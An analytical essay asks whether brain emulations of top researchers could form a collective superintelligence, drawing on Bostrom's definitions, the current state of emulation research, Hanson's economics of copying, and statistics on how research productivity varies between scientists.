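# Copying the Best Researchers: Brain Emulations as a Collective Superintelligence

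## Brain emulation and the question of copying

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of one person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. The plan is to scan a brain, rebuild its working parts in software and run the software on a computer. The person's skills, memories and habits of thought would then exist as data, which anyone who holds it could copy. The person scanned is the original, and each running instance of the emulation is a copy. A copy is identical to its source when it is made but soon differs slightly.

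It is unclear what would follow if the people emulated were the best in their fields. One emulation of an outstanding engineer would add one more outstanding engineer, with a human-level mind. Ten thousand copies of her working at the same time may be something different, because there are not ten thousand people of that ability for any company or government to hire today. Such a group might achieve things far beyond the reach of any existing organisation, or it might amount to no more than a very large department whose members are much alike. The answer also matters for safety, because some people favour emulations over other routes to powerful AI on the ground that the first ones would be no more capable than a human.

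### Emulation and simulation

The standard definition of brain emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They took the word "emulation" from computer science. An emulator of an old home computer can run the old programs because it reproduces, at some level of detail, how the original machine processed them internally. A simulation only has to match the outward results.

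The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O(t) its outputs. The state changes by a rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and determines the outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also f, up to a relabelling of the states.

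Requiring an emulation to match the original brain exactly is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard. People think coherently even though their brains are noisy, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have behaved. For example, an emulated engineer could write a different sentence next Tuesday than the original would have, as long as it is one the original could have written.

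The definition excludes a language model trained on a person's writing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical model trained on somebody's diary. It would pick up the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An engineer's papers, emails and code presumably hold too little as well, so a model trained on them could sound like her and still lack whatever she never wrote down.

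### A scan, a model and a computer

An emulation needs a scan of the brain, a working model of its neurons and how they change, and a computer to run the model.

With present methods, scanning destroys the brain. Technicians chemically preserve the tissue after death, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete diagram of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopes show the shape of neurons well but poorly show the chemistry (receptor types, ion channels, transmitters) that determines how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve single connections while chemical labels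 stay in place. Capturing the right chemistry is important because the brain is destroyed, so a team that later finds it missed an important molecule cannot scan the person again.

The model has to cover processes on very different timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and neuroscientists have had workable equations for this for decades. Connections also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and over days the brain grows new ones and prunes others. Learning consists largely of these slower changes. A model with fixed connection strengths can pass signals along and produce behaviour for a while, but it cannot form lasting memories. An emulated researcher built this way would forget the morning's experiment by the afternoon. The rules behind the slow changes are also the hardest to measure, because the methods that resolve every connection kill the tissue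 and so cannot show how its connections change over time.

The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, estimates that emulating a human brain would take roughly a data centre's worth of computing power.

Emulating a brain does not require a theory of intelligence. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, it is enough to know the low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts interact. A team could in principle gather all of this without knowing how the parts together produce thought.

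### Some human or a particular expert

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce the effects of a mind, from a person emulation, which produces the effects of one particular mind. Copying top researchers requires a person emulation. An emulation of a generic human brain would be a major achievement for many scientific purposes, but it would be close to useless for this one because it would have general human abilities without the decades of training that make a chip designer or a chemist worth copying. That training is stored in the connections of the individual's brain, so the emulation must preserve them.

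How exact the preservation must be is an open question. Even simple animals vary individually. The nervous system of the nematode worm *C. elegans* is so similar from one animal to the next that researchers number its neurons, yet Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much of that variation matters to behaviour. The survey does not cover the preservation of personality. Its project lead, Schons, writes separately in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the accuracy needed for an identity-preserving emulation is "absolutely unclear".

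Emulation could also succeed only partly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, raises the possibility of low-fidelity emulations that are humanlike without being copies of anyone in particular, or humanlike at some tasks and alien in other respects. A scan of a brilliant engineer could produce an emulation that talks sensibly and perhaps passes for a person but cannot do her job.

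For copying researchers, the test that matters is whether an emulation can do a researcher's job. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed a neuroscientist who had attended the Oxford workshop, and used the roadmap's criterion of "social role-fit emulation" to set aside questions of consciousness. Whether an emulation feels anything is a serious question, but the same criterion suits copying because an emulation's output as a researcher depends on what it can do.

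### Where the field stands

The worm is the oldest case. Biologists published the wiring diagram of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), represents 136 of those neurons together with a simulated body and surroundings, and it reproduces the zigzag crawl by which a worm steers towards a chemical. It does not learn, and it does not represent any individual worm. This is modest progress for four decades, and an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues helps to explain it. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, which let them measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

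The fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, and complete wiring diagrams now exist for a female's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons and, according to Schons, checked it successfully against the known circuits for feeding and grooming. In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, made a much larger claim. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, and that the body then showed several behaviours.

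The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming routines were already part of the body software. The brain model only switched them on, and a random signal fed into such a body could also produce what looks like fly behaviour. The foundation also asks whether the system carries the memories or connection strengths of an individual fly. If it does not, it is "a generic model, not an upload". This objection is fair even if the demonstration was sound engineering, and the same distinction between a generic model and an upload decides whether anyone could copy an expert.

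Work on the mouse has covered only pieces of its brain, which has some 70 million neurons. The largest piece anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with around 120,000 neurons. The Allen Institute describes a model of 230,000 neurons from one column of the same region, but mouse models still rely partly on assumptions about which cells connect. In the human brain, researchers have imaged a piece of similar size and fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

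According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the short summary published with the survey, a shortage of experimental data is holding brain emulation back, rather than a shortage of hardware or algorithms. A modern laptop can run an insect-sized model, but choosing the model's parameters is hard because a wiring diagram shows the connections without showing how strongly each one acts. That information has to come from recordings of living brains, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Data on wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Passive recording is often not enough, because different model settings can reproduce the same activity, and researchers can tell them apart only by deliberately interfering with the neurons.

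One project trained models on recordings of 284 worms, and the models could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead, or about 14 seconds. If the observed trend held, predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The gap is far wider for humans. Single-neuron recordings come only from clinical settings and cover only tiny volumes of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how structure determines function, then inferring function in larger brains largely from the scan. Copying a particular engineer depends on that inference, because nobody will have recorded most of her neurons while she was alive.

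Researchers working on brain emulation are fairly hopeful about small brains. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains, and a few decades for a human brain. The human estimate does not distinguish between emulating a generic brain and emulating a particular person's, which should take longer.

### The expected order of emulation and AI

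Most people who compare the two now expect human-level de novo AI (AI that engineers design or train from scratch) to arrive before the first human emulation. Schons already credits language models with surpassing humans in many cognitive tasks, while no emulation of any mammal exists. Funding also favors AI. According to the survey's summary, worldwide spending on basic neuroscience has been roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, while hundreds of billions now go into AI. Early expert opinion also leaned toward AI, though not uniformly. The reading group cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation got 0 per cent among the 100 most-cited AI authors and 46 per cent in another of the groups surveyed.

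Progress in brain emulation depends partly on AI. AI-driven tracing has already helped to cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. More capable AI could bring human emulation forward, but emulations would then arrive after that AI and have to compete with it for work. Halting AI development might reverse the order, but only if the halt lasted until emulation was ready.

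### An early economics of copying

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), the first careful treatment of copying, supposed that brain emulation would arrive before AI designed from scratch. It assumed that designing intelligence would be one of the hardest tasks people ever take on, so computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone could program them to think. Modelling small brain parts might be easier. Hanson compared it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works.

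His main example is an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for company and is offered a copy of herself, paid for by someone else. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. It could start work at once, since it would not need a childhood or law school. As long as wages stay above the minimum she would accept for a copy, she has reason to agree to more copies. Hanson concluded that even a few emulations who reason like this would pull contract lawyers' wages down towards the lowest that any of these emulations would accept, and that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of one person.

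Training then resembles software development, with a large cost paid once and a small cost for each further copy, so the ablest workers are the natural ones to copy. But Hanson cautioned that while contract law, his own example, may suit a large number of standardised workers, a big family of copies could be at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity because its members think too much alike. Science and engineering depend on creativity, and in the essay Hanson does not work out what a thousand copies of one scientist would achieve together.

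## What collective superintelligence means

The most ambitious claim about a large group of copies is that it would form a collective superintelligence, a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general cognitive domains, and he distinguishes three forms.

### Speed, quality and number

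A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. According to Bostrom, it would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above chimpanzees, which do not reach human intelligence even with intensive training.

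A collective superintelligence is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Each member must be a whole mind, so a single emulation spread over a thousand processors would not qualify, though it might be very fast.

Running an emulation faster is different from running more copies of it. Consider a project that would take one engineer 10,000 hours. A single emulation of her running at 10,000 times human speed would finish it in an hour. Ten thousand copies at ordinary speed would also finish in an hour if the project splits into 10,000 independent pieces. But if each step needs the result of the step before, only one copy can work at a time, and the project takes the full 10,000 hours, which is more than a year without a break.

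*Superintelligence 5*, a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, infers that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, since it can do the parallel tasks one after another. A possible exception is a group whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind could also vary its approach over time. This exception would hardly apply to copies of one engineer, because they all start with the same knowledge.

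### More members or better organisation

Bostrom argues that collectives do best on problems that people can break into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. For example, different people can design the components of a space shuttle or run the branches of a hamburger chain. Collectives also suit tasks that combine many perspectives and skills. A collective can be improved by adding members, finding abler ones or organising their work better. Copying the best researchers would both add members and raise their average ability, but someone would still have to work out how to organise them.

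AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists experimental studies of group performance, most of which found that groups outperformed individuals. In a 1924 study of weight estimates, group averages beat individual guesses, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. In a 1952 study of problems modelled on the game of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study tested groups on puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and checkers, and found that performance depended more on the members' ability to coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence. This suggests that filling an organisation with brilliant people isn't enough to make the organisation brilliant. However, these studies used small groups and modest tasks, and it's unclear how far the results apply to thousands of people doing research.

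The improvement would have to be enormous. Bostrom says that a 50 per cent increase in world population would not turn humanity into a collective superintelligence, and neither would a teaching method that cut the school day from six hours to four. He does count the civilisation of MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. The threshold lies somewhere between 1.5 times and a million times the present population, so it is hard to tell from the definition how many copies would be enough.

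MegaEarth is only loosely integrated, because its people cooperate much as people do now. Bostrom thinks a collective that became integrated enough could turn into a single large mind, and so into a quality superintelligence. The first emulations would be far from this, because they could not exchange memories as files and would have to talk and write to each other, which takes time and effort.

### Four hard cases

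A large corporation clearly meets the membership clause, but it is more doubtful whether it has enough breadth. Miles's AI safety video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* uses the example of SpaceX, which designs better rockets than any individual engineer could. Miles accepts that this makes SpaceX superintelligent at rocket design, but argues that one domain is not enough, since a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic in the same sense. The online essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues instead that organisations do have intelligence, because they have preferences and great power to act on them. It also reports Muehlhauser's objection that they are less versatile than humans.

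Even a corporation active in every industry would fail the margin clause, because it is one of the current systems that a collective superintelligence has to surpass. The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), says that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they have capabilities that people lack on their own. He has a good case when organisations are compared with single people, but Bostrom defines the collective form by comparison with other organisations as well.

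Some members of the reading group found this confusing. One objected that it is hard to see how the concept can be useful in an argument if "superintelligence" means one level of ability for a single mind and a much higher level for a group. This is a reasonable complaint about the general theory, but for copied researchers the higher standard is the useful one. Companies and governments already have organisations that outperform any individual, so a group of copies changes their position only if it can do much more than those organisations.

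A reader's comment under the AI Impacts article proposes a stricter test, under which an agent must be "instrumentally efficient", meaning that no human can reliably point to a better way of reaching its goals. Corporations fail this test, since their share prices often jump when they dismiss a chief executive whom the market had long recognised as bad. The test is too strict for defining collective superintelligence, because a group of copies could make visible mistakes every week and still outperform every company and laboratory.

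The world's scientists are a larger and broader collective than any company, with millions of members. They fall short of collective superintelligence only because Bostrom requires a system to far outperform those of the early twenty-first century, which makes existing science the baseline. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and he allows that humanity today could be regarded as approaching superintelligence by the standard of that time.

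A thousand copies of one physicist would satisfy the membership clause, but their main problem would be breadth. They might make her speciality the best-staffed in the world and pass the margin test there, but they would know only what she knew, so they would be beginners in chemistry, law and logistics. Some could retrain, but this would take them years of study, as it would take her, unless they also ran faster than she did. Even then, a gifted physicist might not become a gifted chemist. Until they had retrained, the group would be exceptional in one domain, like SpaceX in Miles's example.

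Suppose the same thousand copies then face a proof that a single mind has to understand as a whole. Bostrom describes such problems as having many complex interdependencies and no solution steps that can be verified independently. The copies cannot divide the work, so the group performs about as well as its best member and fails the margin clause on this problem.

A thousand copies of the physicist get more attempts at the proof than she would alone. If each copy had an independent chance p of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)^1000, or about 63 per cent when p is one in a thousand. Since copies think alike, as Hanson cautioned, their attempts would not be independent and the real gain would be smaller. Extra copies also help only if p is above zero, meaning that the physicist had some chance of finding the proof herself.

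Failing at this proof would not by itself disqualify the thousand copies, because the definition concerns overall performance across many domains. A group could meet it and still be unable to solve some problems.

### Whether quantity can replace quality

How much it matters that the group can't solve these problems directly depends on whether it could find another way to solve them. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building better tools or better minds. He argues that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Present-day humanity also has this indirect reach if it will eventually build any form of superintelligence, but a superintelligence would get there sooner.

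We can fairly easily picture how a collective of emulations could build a qualitatively smarter mind. Bostrom points out that researchers could add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or make its neurons more excitable, and see what happens. A thousand copies could run different trials at once and check each result separately, so the work suits a collective. The argument is weaker if building a better mind takes a single insight that no human can have, because a collective of human-level minds could then work for a very long time without building anything smarter than itself. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and we can't infer from equal indirect reach how many years it would take to build such a mind.

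Bostrom thinks numbers help much less with direct reach. He sees no definite ranking of the three forms, since it depends on how fast, clever or large each one is, but he calls quality superintelligence the most capable in some vague sense. He writes that in some fields "quantity is a poor substitute for quality". Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce its equal. Similarly, AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, says that ten thousand average physicists would probably fail to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

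Both thought experiments compare a crowd of ordinary minds with one exceptional mind. But if the ten thousand are emulations of Einstein, the group can do at least what Einstein could do alone, so the objection no longer applies to general relativity. It still applies to anything Einstein could never have understood. Bostrom thinks there are probably problems that no number of unenhanced humans could solve, perhaps including some scientific breakthroughs. He admits that he cannot say clearly what they are, and this part of the dispute is hard to settle with evidence.

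There is more evidence at the human level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discusses "returns on population", or how much more a population can do as it grows. His main example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team, in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. The team chose each move by majority vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move and four young chess stars and another master advising them. The team played far better than its strongest individual member could have. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves, although by Yudkowsky's rough count his opponents had ten thousand times as many synapses.

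Yudkowsky attributes the result partly to differences in skill and partly to limits on communication. Most of the voters were too weak to contribute much, and nobody could copy the best player's skill into the others. A player who had analysed a position deeply could only describe that state of mind to the others, not transfer it. Emulation would remove the difference in skill, since every member could start as a copy of the strongest player, but members would still have to explain their thoughts in words. The game is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Yudkowsky notes in a footnote, Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during play, while the team could not see his thinking.

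He applies the same reasoning to research and concludes that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. In his judgement, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were many more scientists in the later period. He concedes that he formed this impression from a great distance. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* goes further, claiming that, to a first approximation, adding more scientists now accomplishes nothing. That participant relied on a personal count of significant advances from four lists, and another doubted that progress would continue at its present rate if science shrank back to its size in the 1700s. The weaker claim that returns diminish as scientists are added is enough to cast doubt on MegaEarth, because its 700,000 geniuses might not make 700,000 times as many great discoveries as one.

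For copies, the reason for poor scaling matters more than the exact rate. Yudkowsky suggests that discoveries may have to come one after another, since nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. If this is the cause, copies will hit the same limit as other researchers. He puts more weight on how people organise science, and speculates that any organisation has room for only a few "heroes" before other talented people stop trying. He thinks these organisational problems need not affect an AI running on more hardware. Emulations are a harder case because they would have human minds and presumably the same concern with status.

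Copying would also reduce other inefficiencies on Yudkowsky's list, such as years of schooling, which a copy does not need. He also argues that the brainpower of seven billion people should be worth at least as much as seven billion telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and that civilisation achieves far less. If he is right, a group of very able copies might overtake much larger organisations without any copy being cleverer than the best human. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that enough copies would amount to a better kind of mind.

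### A criterion for groups of copies

A group of copies can be judged a collective superintelligence by its results, without settling the nature of its intelligence. It qualifies if it outperforms the best existing organisations by a wide margin across many broad and dissimilar fields, such as drug development, engineering, finance and military planning. In each field, it has to beat the leading company, laboratory or agency, since beating the leading individual would show only that it is a good organisation.

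Unlike Bostrom's, this criterion compares the copies with the organisations of their own day. His baseline stays fixed in the early twenty-first century, but the first emulations may well arrive after human-level AI, when the best organisations will already be using it. A group that would have amazed people in 2014 might then be unremarkable, so the later baseline is better for judging how much power the copies would give their owner.

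The criterion also doesn't require good judgement. In Bostrom's example, an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology still qualifies even though it neglects precautions against a catastrophe, grows explosively for a short time and then collapses.

A thousand copies of the best chip designer might put every chip company out of business, but they would not be a collective superintelligence, because they would lead in only one field. A group of the same size copied from leading people in many fields would be more likely to have the necessary breadth, but with fewer copies in each field, it would be harder for the group to lead by the necessary margin.

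## How unequal scientists are, and what copying the best would gain

The lead a group of copies could gain over its rivals depends partly on how much better its members are than the people those rivals can hire. If the best chemist in 10,000 does twice as much good work as an average chemist, 1,000 copies of her would do as much as 2,000 average chemists, whom a government could recruit instead. If she does 25 times as much, matching the copies would take 25,000 average chemists, and recruiting that many would be far harder.

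Most studies of research output find a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total. They agree less about the shape of the tail. Copying a great scientist would reproduce only the part of their record that comes from the scientist, and it is unclear how large that part is.

### Counting papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how often each name beginning with A or B appeared in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. He also counted names in a set of historical tables of physics up to 1900, which he hoped would reflect quality as well as volume because they listed only outstanding contributions.

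Both counts gave nearly the same pattern, known as Lotka's law. The law, as restated in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977), is that the number of people who make n contributions is about 1/n² of the number who make one. For every 600 authors with a single paper, there would be about 150 with two, 67 with three and six with ten. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, the law implies that single-paper authors make up 1/1.64 of the total, or about 61 per cent. Among Lotka's chemists the actual share was 57.9 per cent.

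Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, reexamined the full data. The 6,891 chemists had 22,934 works, an average of 3.3 each. The most prolific, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346, about a hundred times the average. The 1,325 physicists had 3,398 contributions, and the most prolific had 48. Lotka fitted exponents of 1.888 for chemistry and 2.021 for physics, close to the 2 of an inverse-square law.

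His method was weakest for the most productive scientists, who matter most for copying. When he fitted the law, he left out chemists with more than 30 works and physicists with more than 17, which excluded 17 per cent of the chemistry works and 13 per cent of the physics works. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, which statisticians now consider an unreliable way to identify such a law. He also credited each joint paper only to its senior author, so Abderhalden's 346 works include the labour of junior colleagues, whom a scan of Abderhalden's brain would not have captured.

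Lotka's law cannot hold at the highest levels of output. An exact inverse-square law would mean that about twelve of the 6,891 chemists had more than 346 works, but none did. It would also make the average infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Lotka's law shows that output is very unequal, but we cannot use it to calculate how many times the average the best chemist in ten thousand produces.

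### Why differences might multiply

The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some people create new science at least fifty times faster than others, judging by their publications. People differ far less in simpler activities, such as running a mile or speaking quickly. Shockley proposed that research output depends on several factors that multiply together, an explanation that does allow the calculation.

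Suppose a discovery takes five steps: choosing a problem, getting the experiment to work, noticing what matters in the results, deciding when to stop, and writing up the work. If a scientist's output depends on her abilities at each step multiplied together, a chemist who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at every step produces 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as much, rather than the 1.5 times she would produce if the abilities were added. If abilities multiply, someone who is excellent at four steps but hopeless at the fifth produces almost nothing.

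When output is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and such a sum tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. Output itself then follows a lognormal distribution, with most people bunched at the low end and a long tail of very productive ones. According to *Economic returns of research*, Shockley found this shape among 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The physicist Clarence Zener followed up his work in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968). In a typical large laboratory, more than a third of the professional staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers.

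Larger studies since then largely support Shockley's lognormal distribution for most researchers. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) covers authors in six journals and fits their output with a lognormal curve for most authors and a power law, like Lotka's, for the most prolific. *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields* (2010), based on forty years of research in Slovenia, reports that citations to individual papers follow a power law. When the same work is grouped by researcher, the distribution is lognormal or, in special cases, exponential. The distribution by researcher is the relevant one here because emulation would copy researchers.

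*Economic returns of research* notes that a wide lognormal distribution can look like a power law over quite a large range. The two differ most at the extreme, where there are few people to count, so an estimate for someone at the 1-in-10,000 level is partly an extrapolation, whichever curve we use.

### What the spread is worth

If scientists' output is lognormally distributed, the gain from copying the best depends on one number, σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. A scientist who is z standard deviations above the median on this log scale produces exp(zσ − σ²/2) times the average. At the 1-in-10,000 level, z is 3.72, so if σ is 1, that scientist produces exp(3.72 − 0.5), or about 25, times the average.

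If output instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the mean, which might be reasonable for a physical skill, the person at the same level would produce only 1 + 0.2 × 3.72, or about 1.7, times the average.

| Distribution of output | Best in 100, as a multiple of the average | Best in 10,000, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread 20% of the mean | 1.5 | 1.7 |
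| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 6.2 | 25 |

The wider the spread, the more it is worth searching for the best person to copy. With σ at 1, a project that copies the best chemist in ten thousand gets four times as much from each copy as one that copies the best in a hundred. With σ at 0.5, it gets twice as much. With a normal distribution, it gets only about 19 per cent more, so if a great chemist refused to be copied, a good one who volunteered would do nearly as well.

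The most recent estimate of the spread, from *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025), is large. It is based on a survey rather than on counts of papers. The survey asked professors at roughly 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. A professor who can turn extra money into a lot of research should be willing to give up more salary for it, so the survey answers can be used to infer how productive each professor expects to be. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

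Within major fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was estimated to produce about 52 times as much as the one at the 10th, given the same funding and time. The ratio fell to about 29 when Bertolotti and colleagues compared professors within narrower fields and tried to control for other differences. If the distribution were lognormal, these ratios would mean a σ of about 1.5 or 1.3, and the best researcher in ten thousand would be as productive as 94 or 56 average ones.

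I would not put much weight on such high multiples. The survey used hypothetical choices to measure what professors believe about themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as plausible upper bounds. They also cannot tell how much of the difference comes from fixed ability and how much from advantages a researcher has built up over the years.

### Ability and luck

A scientist's success depends on at least three things: her ability, the setting she works in and luck. A copy would have her skill, knowledge and taste in problems, but not her laboratory, her students, her standing with editors or the luck that turned one of her projects into a famous discovery.

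*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Q-model, the best-known attempt to separate lasting ability from luck. Its main results come from 2,887 physicists with careers of at least twenty years, and it measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years. It found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of her papers. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while the chemist John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale forced him to retire.

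This pattern looks like pure chance, so Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper is a random draw from one common pool and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. It failed. Among other things, it could not explain why the most successful papers tend to come from people whose other papers also do well. They therefore added a personal factor, Q:

impact of a paper = Q × p

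Here p is the potential of the project, which varies from paper to paper and comes from the same distribution for every scientist. Q is specific to each scientist and stays the same throughout her career. Three physicists who had each written about a hundred papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

Luck accounts for about 82 per cent of the variation in impact between papers, since the variance of log p is 0.93 and that of log Q is only 0.21. Over a long career the luck averages out, leaving Q. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers and found that Q differed by no more than chance would produce in 95.1 per cent of them. This stability is encouraging for copying, because a factor that lasts for decades is more likely to be in the scientist's head than one that comes and goes.

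The same variances suggest a smaller gain than the survey does. A scientist at the 1-in-10,000 level has a Q about five times the average. Scientists also differ in how many papers they write, and those with high Q write slightly more. For Q and the number of papers together, the 1-in-10,000 level is about 16 times the average. This figure overstates what a copy would inherit, because the number of papers presumably depends on how many students and assistants a scientist has.

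I calculated these multiples from the published variances, and they extrapolate well beyond a sample of 2,887. The sample also leaves out people who gave up research early, so the measured spread is probably smaller than the spread among everyone who starts a career in physics.

A long record is a much better guide to which researcher to copy than a single famous paper. In the model, luck explains most of the success of a paper so highly cited that only one in ten thousand does better, so its author would typically have a Q only about twice the median. A company that copied the author of the most famous paper in a field would mostly be paying for luck that the copies do not have. Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in estimating Q falls below 10 per cent after twenty papers.

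Even with a perfect estimate of Q, we would not know how much of it a copy would inherit. Sinatra and colleagues do not know where Q comes from. It hardly changes when they leave out any one collaborator, which is evidence that it doesn't come from a single brilliant partner. But education, current institution, the size of the research community and publication habits could all affect Q, and the equation would be the same if they did. A physicist who spends forty years at a leading university could have a stable Q partly because her setting is stable.

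### Advantages that accumulate

Setting is hard to separate from ability because early success improves the setting. A scientist whose first paper is well received gets a better job, more money and better students, which help her write the next one. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. Economists and sociologists also call it cumulative advantage.

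Cumulative advantage, in which past success makes further success more likely, can create large inequalities between people of identical ability. Suppose two equally good chemists have one paper each. Every new grant produces one paper, and each chemist's chance of winning it equals her share of all the papers so far. After many grants, the first chemist's share is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent. One time in five, one of the two ends up with at least nine times as many papers as the other. Anyone who looked only at their records would choose to copy the chemist with more papers, but her copies would be no better than copies of the other.

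This example leaves out what the winner learns along the way. By the time of the scan, she will have run more experiments, met more good researchers and had more practice at judging projects, and her brain will reflect that experience. Cumulative advantage can turn into real skill, which a copy would keep whatever its origin. Her reputation would not carry over as fully. Editors and funders might at first treat each copy as they treated her, but grants and readers' attention are limited, so a thousand copies cannot each have the share that she had.

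Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that about half of the variance in output between researchers comes from differences in productivity, and the rest largely from differences in funding and time. Suppose, then, that σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, is 1, and that half the variance comes from the person and half from setting and luck that do not carry over to copies. A chemist whose record is at the 1-in-10,000 level has produced 25 times the average, probably because both her ability and her circumstances were unusually good. In ordinary settings, we would expect each of her copies to produce about 6 times the average.

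A company would do better if it could measure ability directly and pick someone at the 1-in-10,000 level. Each copy would then produce about 11 times the average. This is still less than 25 times, because ability alone varies less than output does. Half may also be too large a share to attribute to the person, since Bertolotti and colleagues count accumulated advantages as part of productivity.

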